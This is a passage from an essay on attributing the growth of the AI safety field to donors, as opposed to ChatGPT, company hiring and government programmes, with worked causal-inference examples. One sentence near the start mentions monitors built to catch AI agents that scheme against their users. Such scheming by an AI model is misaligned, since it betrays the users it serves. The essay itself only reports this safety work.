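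It is unclear how much of this was company money. A commenter on the forum thread *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* claims, without giving a source, that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. If so, at least $5 million of the programme should be counted as philanthropic funding. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists a further 11 projects worth more than $5 million in total. The grantees include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users.

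The fellowships are too recent to have produced much of the growth so far. Anthropic announced its fellows programme in December 2024. OpenAI's first fellowship began less than a month ago, on 14 September 2026, and runs until 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026).

### Why the causes cannot simply be subtracted

Subtracting everyone whom a government or company pays from the field's total growth does not isolate the donors' share, even as an accounting exercise, because some programmes mix money from all three sources. The Alignment Project's £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total, and unstated sums from philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. It also includes Canadian government money. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four projects in CIFAR's programme joined the British one, at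 up to C$165,000 a year each, so adding the British and Canadian totals counts that money twice.

Better accounts could fix the double counting, but the causes also affect one another. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy said it aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. Its reasons included the surge of interest in AI, changes in its assets, and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded similar work. ChatGPT was also making researchers curious about language models, so it is a confounder that affected both funding and research.

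Ignoring a cause that increases both funding and the number of researchers can lead to a large error. Suppose that ChatGPT led donors to spend an extra $50 million, which brought in 300 researchers, and that ChatGPT also brought in another 500 through curiosity and company jobs. Comparing the years before and after would show $50 million more in grants and 800 more researchers, or 16 researchers per million dollars, even though the grants brought in only 6 per million.

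Donors reacted to ChatGPT more slowly than researchers could, since a student could change topic in a week. Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks had not increased much by the end of 2023 because it spent the year hiring grantmakers. So the extra budgets that ChatGPT helped justify cannot explain why anyone moved into safety research in the first months after its release, although grants from earlier years might.

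Growth in the field also raises funding. Open Philanthropy estimated that the opportunities it considered worth funding had been growing by about 50% a year, because more people were working on catastrophic risks. A larger field produces more good proposals, so a donor with money to spend makes more grants. A chart of annual totals would look the same if grants were making the field larger.

### Crowding in and crowding out

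A grant can also attract money from other funders (crowding in) or replace money they would have given (crowding out). A government programme that a grant crowds in is a mediator of the grant's effect on growth.

The 2015 grant competition may be an early example. Open Philanthropy reported in 2017 that Stuart Russell had advocated putting language similar to the competition's into an NSF call for proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. An NSF programme director had contacted Russell partly because of the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the contact was related to the competition itself.

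That uncertainty matters because, if the letter alone led NSF to Russell, the call would have turned out the same without the $7 million that the institute gave to researchers. An analyst could still credit the outcome to donations that covered the institute's running costs, if there were any, but not to the research grants. Open Philanthropy's contribution probably had little effect on the outcome, because the competition would have gone ahead without it.

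Open Philanthropy also suspected that the competition and its press coverage influenced an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, but it had no specific evidence of a causal connection. The suspicion is reasonable, since officials read the news, but the military has its own reasons to want AI systems whose decisions a person can follow. An analyst should record the link as a possibility and leave it out of the central estimate.

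Tracing such links gets harder as more people take up the subject. According to Granted AI, a website for grant applicants, DARPA and NSF planned another university programme for summer 2026, with awards of $750,000 to $3 million. By then, officials could have become interested in AI safety for many reasons unrelated to a 2015 competition.

NSF's 2023 programme looks like a clearer case of crowding in, because the donors contributed $5 million and the programme offered $20 million. But how much the donors added depends on what NSF would otherwise have spent on the same research.

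| What NSF would have spent on this research without the donors | Money the donors added to it |
|---|---|
| $20 million | None |
| $15 million | $5 million |
| $5 million | $15 million |
| Nothing | $20 million |

In the first case, the donors' money replaced $5 million that NSF would have spent itself. In the last, their $5 million drew in $15 million that would have gone to other subjects. The call mentions systems that competently pursue unintended objectives and invites work on reverse-engineering what a trained model has learned. Both topics are close to the donors' interests, which hints at their influence. But many of the projects that NSF picked resemble the robotics and control research that engineering departments were already doing, so the donors may have changed the wording of the call more than the research.

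The programme also affects one of the measures from the previous section. NSF requires its grantees to acknowledge Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in their publications, so some safety papers that thank Open Philanthropy may come from projects it did not choose and for which it paid about a quarter of the cost.

Crowding in can happen through people and politics as well as joint budgets. Open Philanthropy says that its grantees contributed to the UK's AI Safety Summit of 2023, and Brooks (2024) connects Canada's C$50 million to the declaration that governments signed there. American grants could therefore have helped create Canadian postdocs, though the effect may be very small. If the grants raised the chance of the summit from 80% to 90%, and the summit raised the chance of the Canadian programme from 50% to 80%, then the grants raised the chance of the programme by only three percentage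 points. For 20 postdocs, that is an expected gain of 0.6 postdocs.

Company hiring may also partly mediate the effect of philanthropic funding. Dario Amodei sat on the review panel of the 2015 competition as Open Philanthropy's adviser and later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy thought it possible, without much confidence, that taking part had increased his engagement with AI safety. Nobody knows how many of Anthropic's safety jobs, if any, depended on his taking part, but an analyst who classes all company hiring as organic growth assumes that none did.

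### Drawing the causal diagram

A causal diagram makes these assumptions explicit. The analyst writes down each cause and draws an arrow from it to everything it changes directly. Here, arrows run from ChatGPT to grants, government programmes, company jobs and the number of researchers. Another arrow runs from grants to the number of researchers, because donors pay or train some of them. Arrows also run from grants to government programmes, and from those programmes to the number of researchers.

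ChatGPT is a confounder because it affected both grants and the number of researchers, so the analyst has to control for it by comparing situations in which it had the same influence. Grants also affect the number of researchers through government programmes. These programmes are a mediator, so the analyst should not control for them.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much can disappear when an analyst blocks the wrong route. Suppose each $1 million in grants brings in four researchers directly and also attracts $500,000 of government money. Government money brings in researchers at the same rate, four per million. The full effect of $1 million in grants is then

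4 + (0.5 × 4) = 6 researchers.

If the analyst controls for government spending, that is, compares only cases where governments spent the same amount, the second term drops out. The estimate is then four, which leaves out a third of the donors' effect. The analyst may well have added the control to be fair to governments.

Controlling for a mediator can also bias the estimate of the effect that doesn't pass through it. Suppose two countries' governments spend the same on AI safety, but one country has many grants and the other has almost none. The second country's government must have had some other reason to spend, perhaps a scandal over a dangerous chatbot. If the scandal also pushed local researchers towards safety, that country will gain researchers for a reason the analyst has not measured, and grants will look less useful than they are. The scandal would not bias a comparison that didn't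 control for government spending, as long as it was no more likely in countries without grants.

Whether a programme is a confounder or a mediator also depends on which grants the analyst is studying. The Alignment Project may be partly a result of grants made before 2023, which would make it a mediator for those grants. It may also change how much donors give to alignment in 2026. For the 2026 grants it would be a confounder, because it came first and affects both the grants and the number of researchers. The diagram therefore needs a separate entry for each period, such as "grants before 2023" and "grants in 2026". Separate entries also let the diagram show feedback from growth to funding, since researchers in 2022 can attract grants in 2023 that bring in more researchers in 2025.

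The analyst has to judge which arrows belong in the diagram. Someone who believes that Russell's influence on NSF came from the grants will draw an arrow there, and someone who credits the open letter will not. But their disagreement is then about a particular event, and people who were present could help settle it.

### When causes combine

Even with a correct diagram, credit is hard to assign because several causes may lead the same person to enter the field. Under the usual *but-for test*, a cause gets credit for an outcome that would not have happened without it. When causes overlap, the credit assigned this way may not add up to 100%.

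Suppose a student goes into AI safety after getting a grant and becoming interested in language models through ChatGPT. If either cause would have been enough, she would have found other money to study the subject without the grant, and the grant would still have led her to safety without ChatGPT. Under the but-for test, neither cause then gets any credit, because removing either one alone changes nothing. But she may have needed both, because she would not have applied for the grant without the interest and could not have afforded to pursue the interest without the grant. In that case, each cause gets full credit for her entering the field, so adding their effects together counts her twice.

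Some growth probably required both funding and another cause, while some would have happened with either one alone. The Alignment Project turned down more than nine in ten applicants, which suggests that by 2025 many people were interested enough to write a proposal but lacked the money. For them, a grant and an earlier cause of interest may both have been necessary. 80,000 Hours says field-builders now have an easier start because many people already worry about AI. If that is right, ChatGPT made each course or workshop more effective. But some participants would also have entered the field without a course because they were already worried.

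The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, always gives credits that add up to the total. It imagines adding the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each cause the average of what it adds. With two causes there are two orders. Write *v* for the number of researchers who enter under a given combination of causes. Then

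credit to the grant = ½ [*v*(grant) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(ChatGPT)].

The first bracket is the number of students the grant adds when it comes first, and the second is the number it adds when it comes after ChatGPT. If either cause alone would have been enough, the grant adds one student when it comes first and none when it comes second, so its credit is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If both were needed, the grant adds none when it comes first and one when it comes second, so its credit is again ½. In both cases, the same calculation gives ChatGPT the other half.

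| | Either would have sufficed | Both were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Enters with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Enters with the grant only | 1 | 0 |
| Enters with ChatGPT only | 1 | 0 |
| Enters with both | 1 | 1 |
| But-for credit: grant, ChatGPT | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley credit: grant, ChatGPT | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

The equal split is an accounting rule, not a causal finding. The grant gets half the credit in both columns, but removing it would lose the student in one and make no difference in the other. A donor deciding whether to renew the fellowship needs to know which column the student is in, and the averaging used to calculate the Shapley value removes that information.

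The split also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose the student needed all three of the grant, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. If the analyst lists them separately, the grant gets a third of the credit. Merging GPT-3 and ChatGPT into a single entry, "capability shocks", raises the grant's share to half, even though nothing about the student has changed.

The Shapley rule also requires more counterfactual estimates than the but-for effect of grants, which requires only *N*₀. With five causes, a Shapley calculation requires an estimate for each of 32 combinations, 31 of which never happened. Some of those are very hard to imagine, such as a world with large company safety teams but no impressive language models.

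The Shapley value splits credit for the student equally between the grant and ChatGPT, but dates can sometimes make that split unnecessary. If ChatGPT would have drawn her into the field two years after the grant did, a count of researcher-years credits the grant with those two years.

For the field as a whole, suppose 900 people joined. With neither grants nor ChatGPT, 100 would have joined. With grants alone, 300 would have joined, and with ChatGPT alone, 600. Removing the grants therefore lowers the total by 300, and removing ChatGPT lowers it by 600. Adding these losses to the 100 who would have come anyway gives 1,000, which is more than the number who joined. The Shapley credits are 250 for the grants and 550 for ChatGPT, and adding the same 100 gives 900, the number who joined.

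The causes may have interacted even if their separate effects add up to the total growth. For example, if 100 people needed both causes to enter the field and another 100 would have entered for either one alone, the overcount from the first group cancels the undercount from the second.

The donors' effect, *N* − *N*₀, is 300 in this example, because ChatGPT did happen. That is 33% of the growth. The Shapley rule gives 250, or 28%, because it credits ChatGPT with 50 of the people who would not have come without the grants.

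## Testing attribution by timing

In the 900-person example, the number who would have joined without grants was given. With real data, an analyst has to estimate it, and the easiest evidence to get is dates. An event cannot explain why people joined the field before it happened, but if growth changes sharply soon afterward, the event is worth investigating as a cause.

### Projecting the trend past ChatGPT

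The usual method is the *interrupted time series*. The analyst fits a trend to the years before an event, extends it past the event, and compares it with what happened. For a field that grows exponentially, the trend is

ln *N*ₜ = *a* + *bt*,

where *N*ₜ is the number of researchers in year *t* and *b* sets the growth rate. The gap in a later year is the actual number minus the one on the extended line.

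McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists each technical organisation's founding year and current number of staff. This is enough to rebuild his yearly totals, which count each organisation at its 2025 staff size from the year it was founded.

| Year | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 50 | 56 | 108 | 134 | 154 | 264 | 386 | 522 | 604 |

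ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so 2022 counts as the last year before it. A straight line through the logarithms of the total number of researchers for 2010 to 2022 rises by 18% a year and reaches about 435 in 2025. The actual total is about 170 higher, but those 170 researchers can't all be credited to ChatGPT, because most of the gap had opened before the public could use it. The total in 2022 was already 386, compared with 263 on the line. The gap shrank in proportion to the line, from 47% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

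Other reasonable choices give very different gaps.

| Assumed staffing | Years used | Curve fitted to | Projection for 2025 | Actual minus projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant since founding | 2010–2022 | Logarithms | 435 | +170 |
| Constant since founding | 2016–2022 | Logarithms | 560 | +45 |
| Constant since founding | 2010–2022 | Headcounts | 715 | −110 |
| Steady growth since founding | 2010–2022 | Logarithms | 285 | +320 |

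The projection of 715 is so high because fitting a curve to headcounts minimises errors measured in people. The curve therefore follows the steep rise of 2021 and 2022, where the numbers are largest, and barely reflects the flat early years. Fitting to logarithms gives a 10% error in 2012 the same weight as a 10% error in 2022.

The gap of 320 comes from using McAleese's older assumption of steady growth. Under that assumption, an organisation founded in 2022 does three-quarters of its hiring after ChatGPT, regardless of when it actually hired, whereas under constant staffing it does none. Both assumptions are wrong, since steady growth implies only 185 staff in 2022, fewer than the 197 McAleese counted that year from a shorter list, and constant staffing dates hiring at companies too early. Hiring dates from LinkedIn or archived team pages would improve the estimate more than any refinement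 of the growth curve. Until someone collects them, margins of error calculated by statistical software will be much too narrow, because every year's total relies on the same guesses about staff.

McAleese's 2022 model implied that there would be 484 technical researchers in 2025, 120 fewer than he later counted. Much of the difference is probably due to his later list adding older groups that the earlier one lacked, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTEs, and David Bau's interpretability group, with 12.

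If better data did show a gap, it would mean that something changed after 2022, but the same three years also brought government institutes and a great deal of company hiring. The gap also wouldn't measure the donors' effect, because the trend before 2022 already includes everyone whom grants had brought in. Extending that trend estimates a world with donors and without ChatGPT, whereas *N*₀ describes a world with ChatGPT and without donors.

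ChatGPT could have had an effect even if there is no gap. To keep growing at 21% a year from 386 people, the field has to add 81 people in the first year and 119 in the third, and without ChatGPT it might have run short of recruits. The loss of a large donor in the same month could also have cancelled part of ChatGPT's effect, and many students who became interested in 2023 have yet to take a job. McAleese's list may also miss the newest groups. A commenter under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed that McAleese's revisions keep raising the totals for past years, and estimated that the true current total could be 50% to 100% higher if he tends to discover groups some years after they start.

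### The accelerations of 2020 and 2023

McAleese sees growth quicken around 2020 in the technical field and around 2023 in the non-technical one. In his technical list, organisations founded in 2020 have a total of 20 FTEs, compared with 110 for those founded in 2021 and 122 for those founded in 2022. ChatGPT cannot have prompted anyone to found an organisation in 2021, but it may have prompted some of the hiring counted under that year, because McAleese assumes constant staffing and so counts later hires from the year an organisation was founded.

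Counting organisations instead of staff avoids this problem. The list has 3 technical organisations founded in 2020, 9 in 2021, 14 in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The number founded each year rose clearly before ChatGPT, with no obvious rise afterwards. The real numbers for the earlier years are probably a little higher, because a list compiled in 2025 tends to omit groups that have since closed or changed direction. For example, Encultured AI, which McAleese listed as founded in 2022, is no longer on the list.

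So ChatGPT did not start the technical acceleration. The acceleration followed several years of rising grants, so donors might have started it, but it also followed the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020. Annual data cannot distinguish a delayed response to the grants from a quick response to GPT-3.

The non-technical acceleration fits the release of ChatGPT much better. Organisations founded in 2021 and 2022 have 67 FTEs, and those founded in 2023 and 2024 have 184. Three public bodies, the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, account for 85 of the 184. A government can set up an office in the year it becomes worried, while a technical researcher may need years of training. Still, McAleese found that a straight line fits the non-technical totals well from 2010 to 2025, so the change of pace is not dramatic.

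### The years before ChatGPT

The best period to look for the donors' influence is 2015 to 2021, when their spending was climbing but ChatGPT and the large government programmes had not yet arrived. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruism alone in 2019. McAleese's total for technical staff rose from 56 in 2015 to 264 in 2021. If staff grew steadily after each founding, the total rose from 24 to 117. Both imply growth of about 30% a year, so the staffing assumption has little effect on the growth rate in this period.

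However, deep learning was booming in the same years and drawing students into every part of machine learning. Another commenter on McAleese's 2025 figures suggests that research on making AI more capable has been growing by 30% to 40% a year. That guess rests on more recent data, but if it also holds for 2015 to 2021, safety research grew no faster than capabilities research. Donors could reply that a subject with so few researchers and hardly any university posts couldn't count on attracting a constant share of new students, and that somebody had to make it a possible career. That is plausible, but it is an argument about how the field works, and the dates don't support it over the alternative that safety grew along with the rest of machine learning.

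The numbers are also so small that one professor's change of topic can noticeably alter the growth rate. Of the 208 FTEs added between 2015 and 2021, only 78 belong to organisations founded before 2020, the year of GPT-3, and 52 of those appear in 2016. Nearly half of the 52 are in Jacob Steinhardt's and David Krueger's university groups, and McAleese described the groups' founding dates in 2022 as rough guesses. Moving Krueger's group to a later year would remove 15 people from the 2016 total. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* also collects lower estimates from other sources, of about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021.

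AI companies also employed safety researchers. DeepMind accounts for 30 of the 56 FTEs in 2015, although its safety team was certainly smaller than that at the time. Of the 208 FTEs added by 2021, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 55, and three Open Philanthropy grantees (the Berkeley centre, Redwood Research and MATS) account for 40. Some of the grantees' staff might have worked on safety elsewhere without the grants, and some of the companies' staff might have come through grant-funded training.

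The headcounts for these years are therefore consistent with a large donor effect but don't show its size. They do set an upper limit on how much of today's field the early grants can explain directly. Even if donors caused every addition from 2015 to 2021, that would be 208 of the 548 FTEs added by 2025, or 38%. If staff grew steadily, the share would be 16%. The full effect of the early grants could be larger, because the early arrivals went on to train and hire others, but yearly headcounts can't measure that indirect effect.

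### How long a grant takes to show

Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowships show how the delay between funding and hiring can mislead. If every fellow takes five years to finish, the 2018 class looks for jobs in 2023 and the 2022 class in 2027. None of the 40 fellows would have joined a safety organisation's staff before ChatGPT's release, but the 25 from the first three classes would have been ready to do so between 2023 and 2025. A staff count would show them arriving alongside people whom ChatGPT had attracted, so a comparison of the years before and after its release would wrongly attribute their arrival to ChatGPT. A count of authors would include the same students earlier.

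Other grants work faster. An online course can lead to a job within months, and a professor with a new grant may hire a postdoc within a year. Economists handle such a mixture with a *distributed lag model*, which lets each year's grants affect recruitment over several years:

Δ*N*ₜ = *a* + *b*₀*G*ₜ + *b*₁*G*ₜ₋₁ + … + *b*₅*G*ₜ₋₅.

Here Δ*N*ₜ is the growth in the number of researchers in year *t*, *a* is the growth that would occur without grants, and *G*ₜ is that year's grants in millions of dollars. The coefficient *b*₂, for instance, is the number of researchers that each million dollars adds two years later. The sum of the *b*s is the total number that each million dollars adds over five years.

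The model has seven unknowns, and the years 2015 to 2025 supply eleven observations if the analyst treats grants before 2015 as zero. That might be enough if spending had fluctuated, but it mostly rose. Years with large grants therefore usually followed one another, which makes the effects of different years' grants very hard to separate. Also accounting for GPT-3 and ChatGPT would use up most of the remaining information.

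It helps to set the delays in advance based on what each grant paid for, such as five years for a doctorate and one for a postdoc, because the analyst then has to estimate only the size of the effect. Monthly records of when people took up safety work would help more, because the analyst could distinguish someone who switched in October 2022 from someone who switched in January 2023.

Delays can also rule out a cause. The first fellowships, awarded in 2018, cannot have caused any growth before that year. Someone who claims that the fellowships filled safety teams in 2019 would need to show that fellows left their doctorates early.

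### FTX and ChatGPT

Donors give more when AI looks more important, and a longer series would not remove this basic difficulty. A change in funding unrelated to AI research would help. If a donor loses a fortune in an unrelated business and fewer people then enter the field, the loss of money is a much more convincing explanation for the drop.

The collapse of the FTX exchange looks at first like an ideal test of funding's effect, because it was caused by fraud at a financial company, which had nothing to do with how many students wanted to study AI safety. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, set up the Future Fund in February 2022, and it quickly became a major donor. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger (2024), recalls having expected the fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. The collapse cut the money he expected philanthropists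 to spend on catastrophic risks by more than half.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later, so the largest fall in funding and the largest rise in interest came in the same month. If the field grew in 2023, the lost money may have mattered little, or ChatGPT may have made up for it, and yearly totals for the whole field can't distinguish between these explanations.

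Other donors also reduced the effect of FTX's collapse. Open Philanthropy at first paused most new commitments on catastrophic risks, but Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, announced the end of the pause in early 2023. Open Philanthropy also funded a programme for people who had lost Future Fund grants. In the comments on a forum post by Open Philanthropy, one researcher says that after an FTX grant for his salary fell through, another funder and then Open Philanthropy covered it. His career would show no effect of the collapse, though he might still have needed a grant to continue.

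A proper test needs a list of the grants the Future Fund had promised, how much of each it had paid by November 2022, what replacement money the recipients found, and where they worked in each month from 2021 to 2024. Recipients who had been paid and those still waiting both experienced the release of ChatGPT, so if the second group left safety research more often, the missing money would be a likely reason, unless the fund had paid its strongest grantees first. Berger describes the collapse's effect on budgets but does not report where the affected researchers went.

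The Future Fund's arrival may make a better test than its collapse, because the fund opened nine months before ChatGPT's release. Nearly all of the 14 technical organisations that McAleese dates to 2022 were probably founded before that release. Their founding months and first funders would show how many began after the fund opened and with its money. That count would be an upper limit on the number that owed their start to the fund's grants, because some founders would have found another donor.

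### Too few grantmakers

A shortage of staff can also delay grants when a donor has money to give. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum comment before the 2025 request for proposals that a staff shortage had held back such grants for a year or two. The organisation had struggled to hire people with the technical knowledge to assess them. A test requires delays that are unrelated to the applicant or to public interest in AI, such as when a proposal sits unread because a grantmaker has left.

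According to the same comment, however, when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start. Spending may therefore have been low partly because the field had too few researchers to fund. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) mentions both a failed search for a senior specialist and the organisation's disappointment with its earlier technical grants. The failed search was partly bad luck, but the disappointment could reflect the same weaknesses that kept new people away.

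Staffing did not limit grantmaking very tightly in earlier years either. Berger notes that Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff handling them only doubled. Each person was therefore handling over three times as much money on average.

The expansion since late 2024 is a worse test than the shortage was. Berger says Open Philanthropy built up its technical team because better language models had made safety research more fruitful. Those models could also have attracted researchers directly, so they are again a confounder.

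To use the staff shortage as a test, an analyst would need Open Philanthropy's application records, showing when each proposal arrived, when assessment began, and the reason for any delay. They could then compare applicants who waited because of a vacancy with those who got a prompt answer, and check two or three years later who was working on safety. The comparison would omit people who never applied because the programme looked closed. Neither Favaloro nor Berger reports such a comparison.

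### The fall in the main donor's assets

In 2022 the assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by about half, largely because the share price dropped at Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded and in which he still held a lot of stock. The assets later regained about half of the loss. The drop in Meta's share price gave machine learning students no reason to change topics, so this too looks like an outside cause.

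However, the fall seems to have had little effect on AI grants. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. It responded mainly by giving less than planned to global health. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell received $350 million instead of the $500 million tentatively set aside for them. Berger explains that many global health grants offer similar value for money, so a slightly higher standard excludes many of them. Grants for catastrophic risks vary more, and fewer of them are close to the cutoff.

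Open Philanthropy raised its standard for catastrophic risk grants after FTX failed. Karnofsky (2023), *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, describes ranking nearly all such grants from the previous 18 months. About 40% of the money had gone to grants that would clearly pass the new standard, and another 30% to grants that would pass under certain conditions, for example if they took little time to assess. Yet Karnofsky expected total spending in this area to stay level or rise, because so many good proposals now lacked a funder. The higher standard may therefore have affected who received money more than the total amount available.

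That change could still support a test. An analyst could use the ranking and later applications to find people who would have received a grant in 2021 but were refused one in 2023, and count how many went into safety research anyway. This test would isolate the effect of funding less well than one based on Meta's shares alone, because Karnofsky says the standard also rose because more people were working on these problems. Neither he nor Berger estimates how many researchers the field lost because of the higher standard. The later recovery in assets would be harder to use than the fall, since Meta develops AI and enthusiasm for AI can raise both its share price and the number of people who want to work on safety.

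## Finding a comparison group

A student who missed a grant in 2021 saw ChatGPT on the same day as one who won it. If the winner went into AI safety and the other didn't, ChatGPT alone is a poor explanation. That is what a comparison group offers and a timeline doesn't. But the grant is still only one of three things that can separate the two groups:

observed difference = effect of the grant + selection effect − spillover.

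Suppose 70% of funded students later work on safety, compared with 40% of unfunded ones. If the funded students were already 20 percentage points more likely to do so, and contact with them raised the unfunded students' chances by 10 points, the grant's effect is 30 − 20 + 10 = 20 points. An analyst sees only the 30-point difference, so they need a comparison group for which both the prior difference and the effect of contact are small.

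### Applicants who narrowly missed

Someone who came ninth in a competition for eight fellowships wanted the money, wrote a proposal and nearly persuaded the judges. Comparing people just above and just below the line is a *regression discontinuity* design. If *s* is an applicant's score and *c* the lowest score that wins, the estimated effect is the jump in the outcome at *c*:

*τ* = E[*Y* | *s* just above *c*] − E[*Y* | *s* just below *c*].

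*Y* is 1 if the person later works on safety and 0 otherwise, and E is the average. With many applicants, the analyst fits a line to the outcomes on each side of *c* and measures the gap between the two lines at *c*.

The key assumption is that without the grant, outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cutoff score. It fails if judges move a favourite above the cutoff after seeing the scores, or if some other benefit starts at the same score. Even when it holds, the estimate applies only to people near the cutoff. The effect may be different for the strongest applicants, who might have gone into safety without a grant.

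A 1993 grant program for Soviet scientists provides an unusually clean comparison group. A foundation created by the financier George Soros gave $500 in cash, about a year's salary at the time, to every applicant who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988 and met a few other simple conditions. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists who just met the publication rule with those who just missed it. The payments came only four months after the announcement, so scientists with two papers had little chance of publishing a third in time to qualify.

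At the cutoff, the grant more than doubled a scientist's publications and made recipients more likely to stay in science, particularly outside Moscow. The published version, Ganguli (2017), covers more than 28,000 grantees and finds that the effects were long-lasting.

Three papers is a coarse cutoff, though. A scientist with three papers had published 50% more than one with two, so the groups weren't quite equal to begin with. Ganguli also compared how each group's output changed over time, which removes any difference that would have stayed constant.

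The size of the effect probably depends heavily on the circumstances. Ganguli points out that studies of research funding in rich countries usually find small effects, because people who miss one grant can get another. Soviet scientists after 1991 had almost no other source of funding. A machine learning student who missed a safety fellowship in 2019 would probably have stayed in research and published on something else, so counting publications, as studies of grants often do, could miss the fellowship's effect entirely.

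### Runners-up for the Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students had many more applicants than places. Good Ventures published the number of applicants for 2018, and Open Philanthropy published it for the next three classes.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | Under 4% |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | Under 5% |
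| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | Under 3% |
| 2021 | 4 or 5 | 397 | About 1% |
| 2022 | 11 | Not stated | – |

For 2021, Open Philanthropy mentions four fellows but profiles five. Good Ventures also lists five, with a total of $1.3 million instead of $1 million. Five is probably right, which would bring the overall count to 41 fellows instead of 40.

To study the 2019 class, an analyst would ask Open Philanthropy for its ranking and follow the eight applicants just below the fellows. The other 160 or so rejected applicants would make a larger but much worse comparison group. Open Philanthropy chose fellows partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects, which is closely related to the outcome being studied, whether someone goes into AI safety. Applicants near the bottom of the ranking may have had little such interest, and would have gone into safety less often even if they had won.

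Comparing fellows only with runners-up reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the judges gave up to ten points each for academic ability and for interest in AI's long-term effects. A fellow with 8 for ability and 9 for interest has 17 points, and a runner-up with 10 and 6 has 16. Their totals are close, but the fellow was much more likely to choose safety even without the fellowship. The analyst needs the separate scores, and should check that fellows and runners-up had similar interests and had written similar papers before they applied. If the judges decided by discussion, without scores, there is no cutoff, and the runners-up are only people the judges thought were nearly as good.

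Eight people per group is also very few. Suppose that five years later 6 of the 8 fellows work on safety, and 3 of the 8 runners-up. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the fellowship had no effect. Nine of the 16 people work on safety, and if the fellowship changed nothing, those nine would have done so whichever eight people had won. The probability that exactly *k* of them would be fellows is then

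P(*k*) = C(9, *k*) × C(7, 8 − *k*) / C(16, 8),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The probabilities for six, seven and eight add up to about 0.157. Including equally lopsided results in the runners-up's favour doubles this to 0.31. So even a gap of 75% against 38% would turn up nearly a third of the time by chance.

With 40 people in each group and the same shares (30 fellows and 15 runners-up), the probability falls to about 0.001. All five classes together would provide roughly 40 fellows. But a gap of 37 points is very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, a study would need about 360 people in each group, almost nine times as many fellows as there have ever been.

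A small p-value doesn't rule out selection effects either. If the judges had picked the students who were going to work on safety anyway, comparing 40 fellows with 40 runners-up could produce the same p-value of 0.001.

Some runners-up may have received money from the Future of Life Institute's similar fellowship. In that case, the comparison would measure the effect of one donor's money against another's rather than the effect of philanthropy as a whole.

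Runners-up may have learned about safety from the fellows, in which case comparing the two groups would understate the fellowship's effect. Suppose the fellowship raised fellows' chances of working on safety from 40% to 75%, and contact with them raised the chances of runners-up from 40% to 55%. The comparison would show an effect of 20 percentage points per fellow, but the real effect would be 35 points per fellow and another 15 per runner-up. Rejection can cause the opposite error. A runner-up may take it as a verdict on her prospects and give up on safety, which would make the fellowship look more helpful than it was.

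Some fellows could hardly have changed direction. Open Philanthropy describes one 2022 fellow as a fifth-year student who had already published on how AI systems fail against adversaries. The fellowship may have affected his next job, but probably not his choice of thesis.

No public comparison of fellows with runners-up seems to exist. Open Philanthropy's announcements name only the winners, so an outsider would need its application records to make one. A donor planning a new programme could get a better comparison by choosing at random among the applicants its judges find hardest to rank. The 41 proposals that the British government's Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund are another promising comparison group. However, the project combines public, company and philanthropic money, so the result would not show the effect of private donors alone.

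### Similar researchers who never applied

Without a list of applicants, an analyst can look for people who resemble the grantees. *Matching* pairs each fellow with a non-fellow who started a doctorate in the same year, at a similar university, with similar earlier papers. In a common version, the analyst first estimates each student's probability of winning a fellowship from such characteristics, then pairs winners with non-winners who had nearly the same probability.

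Matching assumes that, among students with the same recorded characteristics, receiving a grant was unrelated to how likely they already were to work on safety. That is hard to believe for this fellowship. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) told graduate students in Santa Barbara that the judges would look for interest in making transformative AI turn out well. Students without that interest had a good reason not to apply, and whether a student had it may not show in their papers.

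Such a hidden difference can look like a large effect. Suppose that half the fellows had a strong earlier interest in AI risk, compared with 10% of their matched partners. Suppose also that 80% of students with that interest and 20% of the rest go into safety, with or without a fellowship. Then 50% of the fellows and 26% of their partners will end up in safety, a gap of 24 points that the fellowship did not cause.

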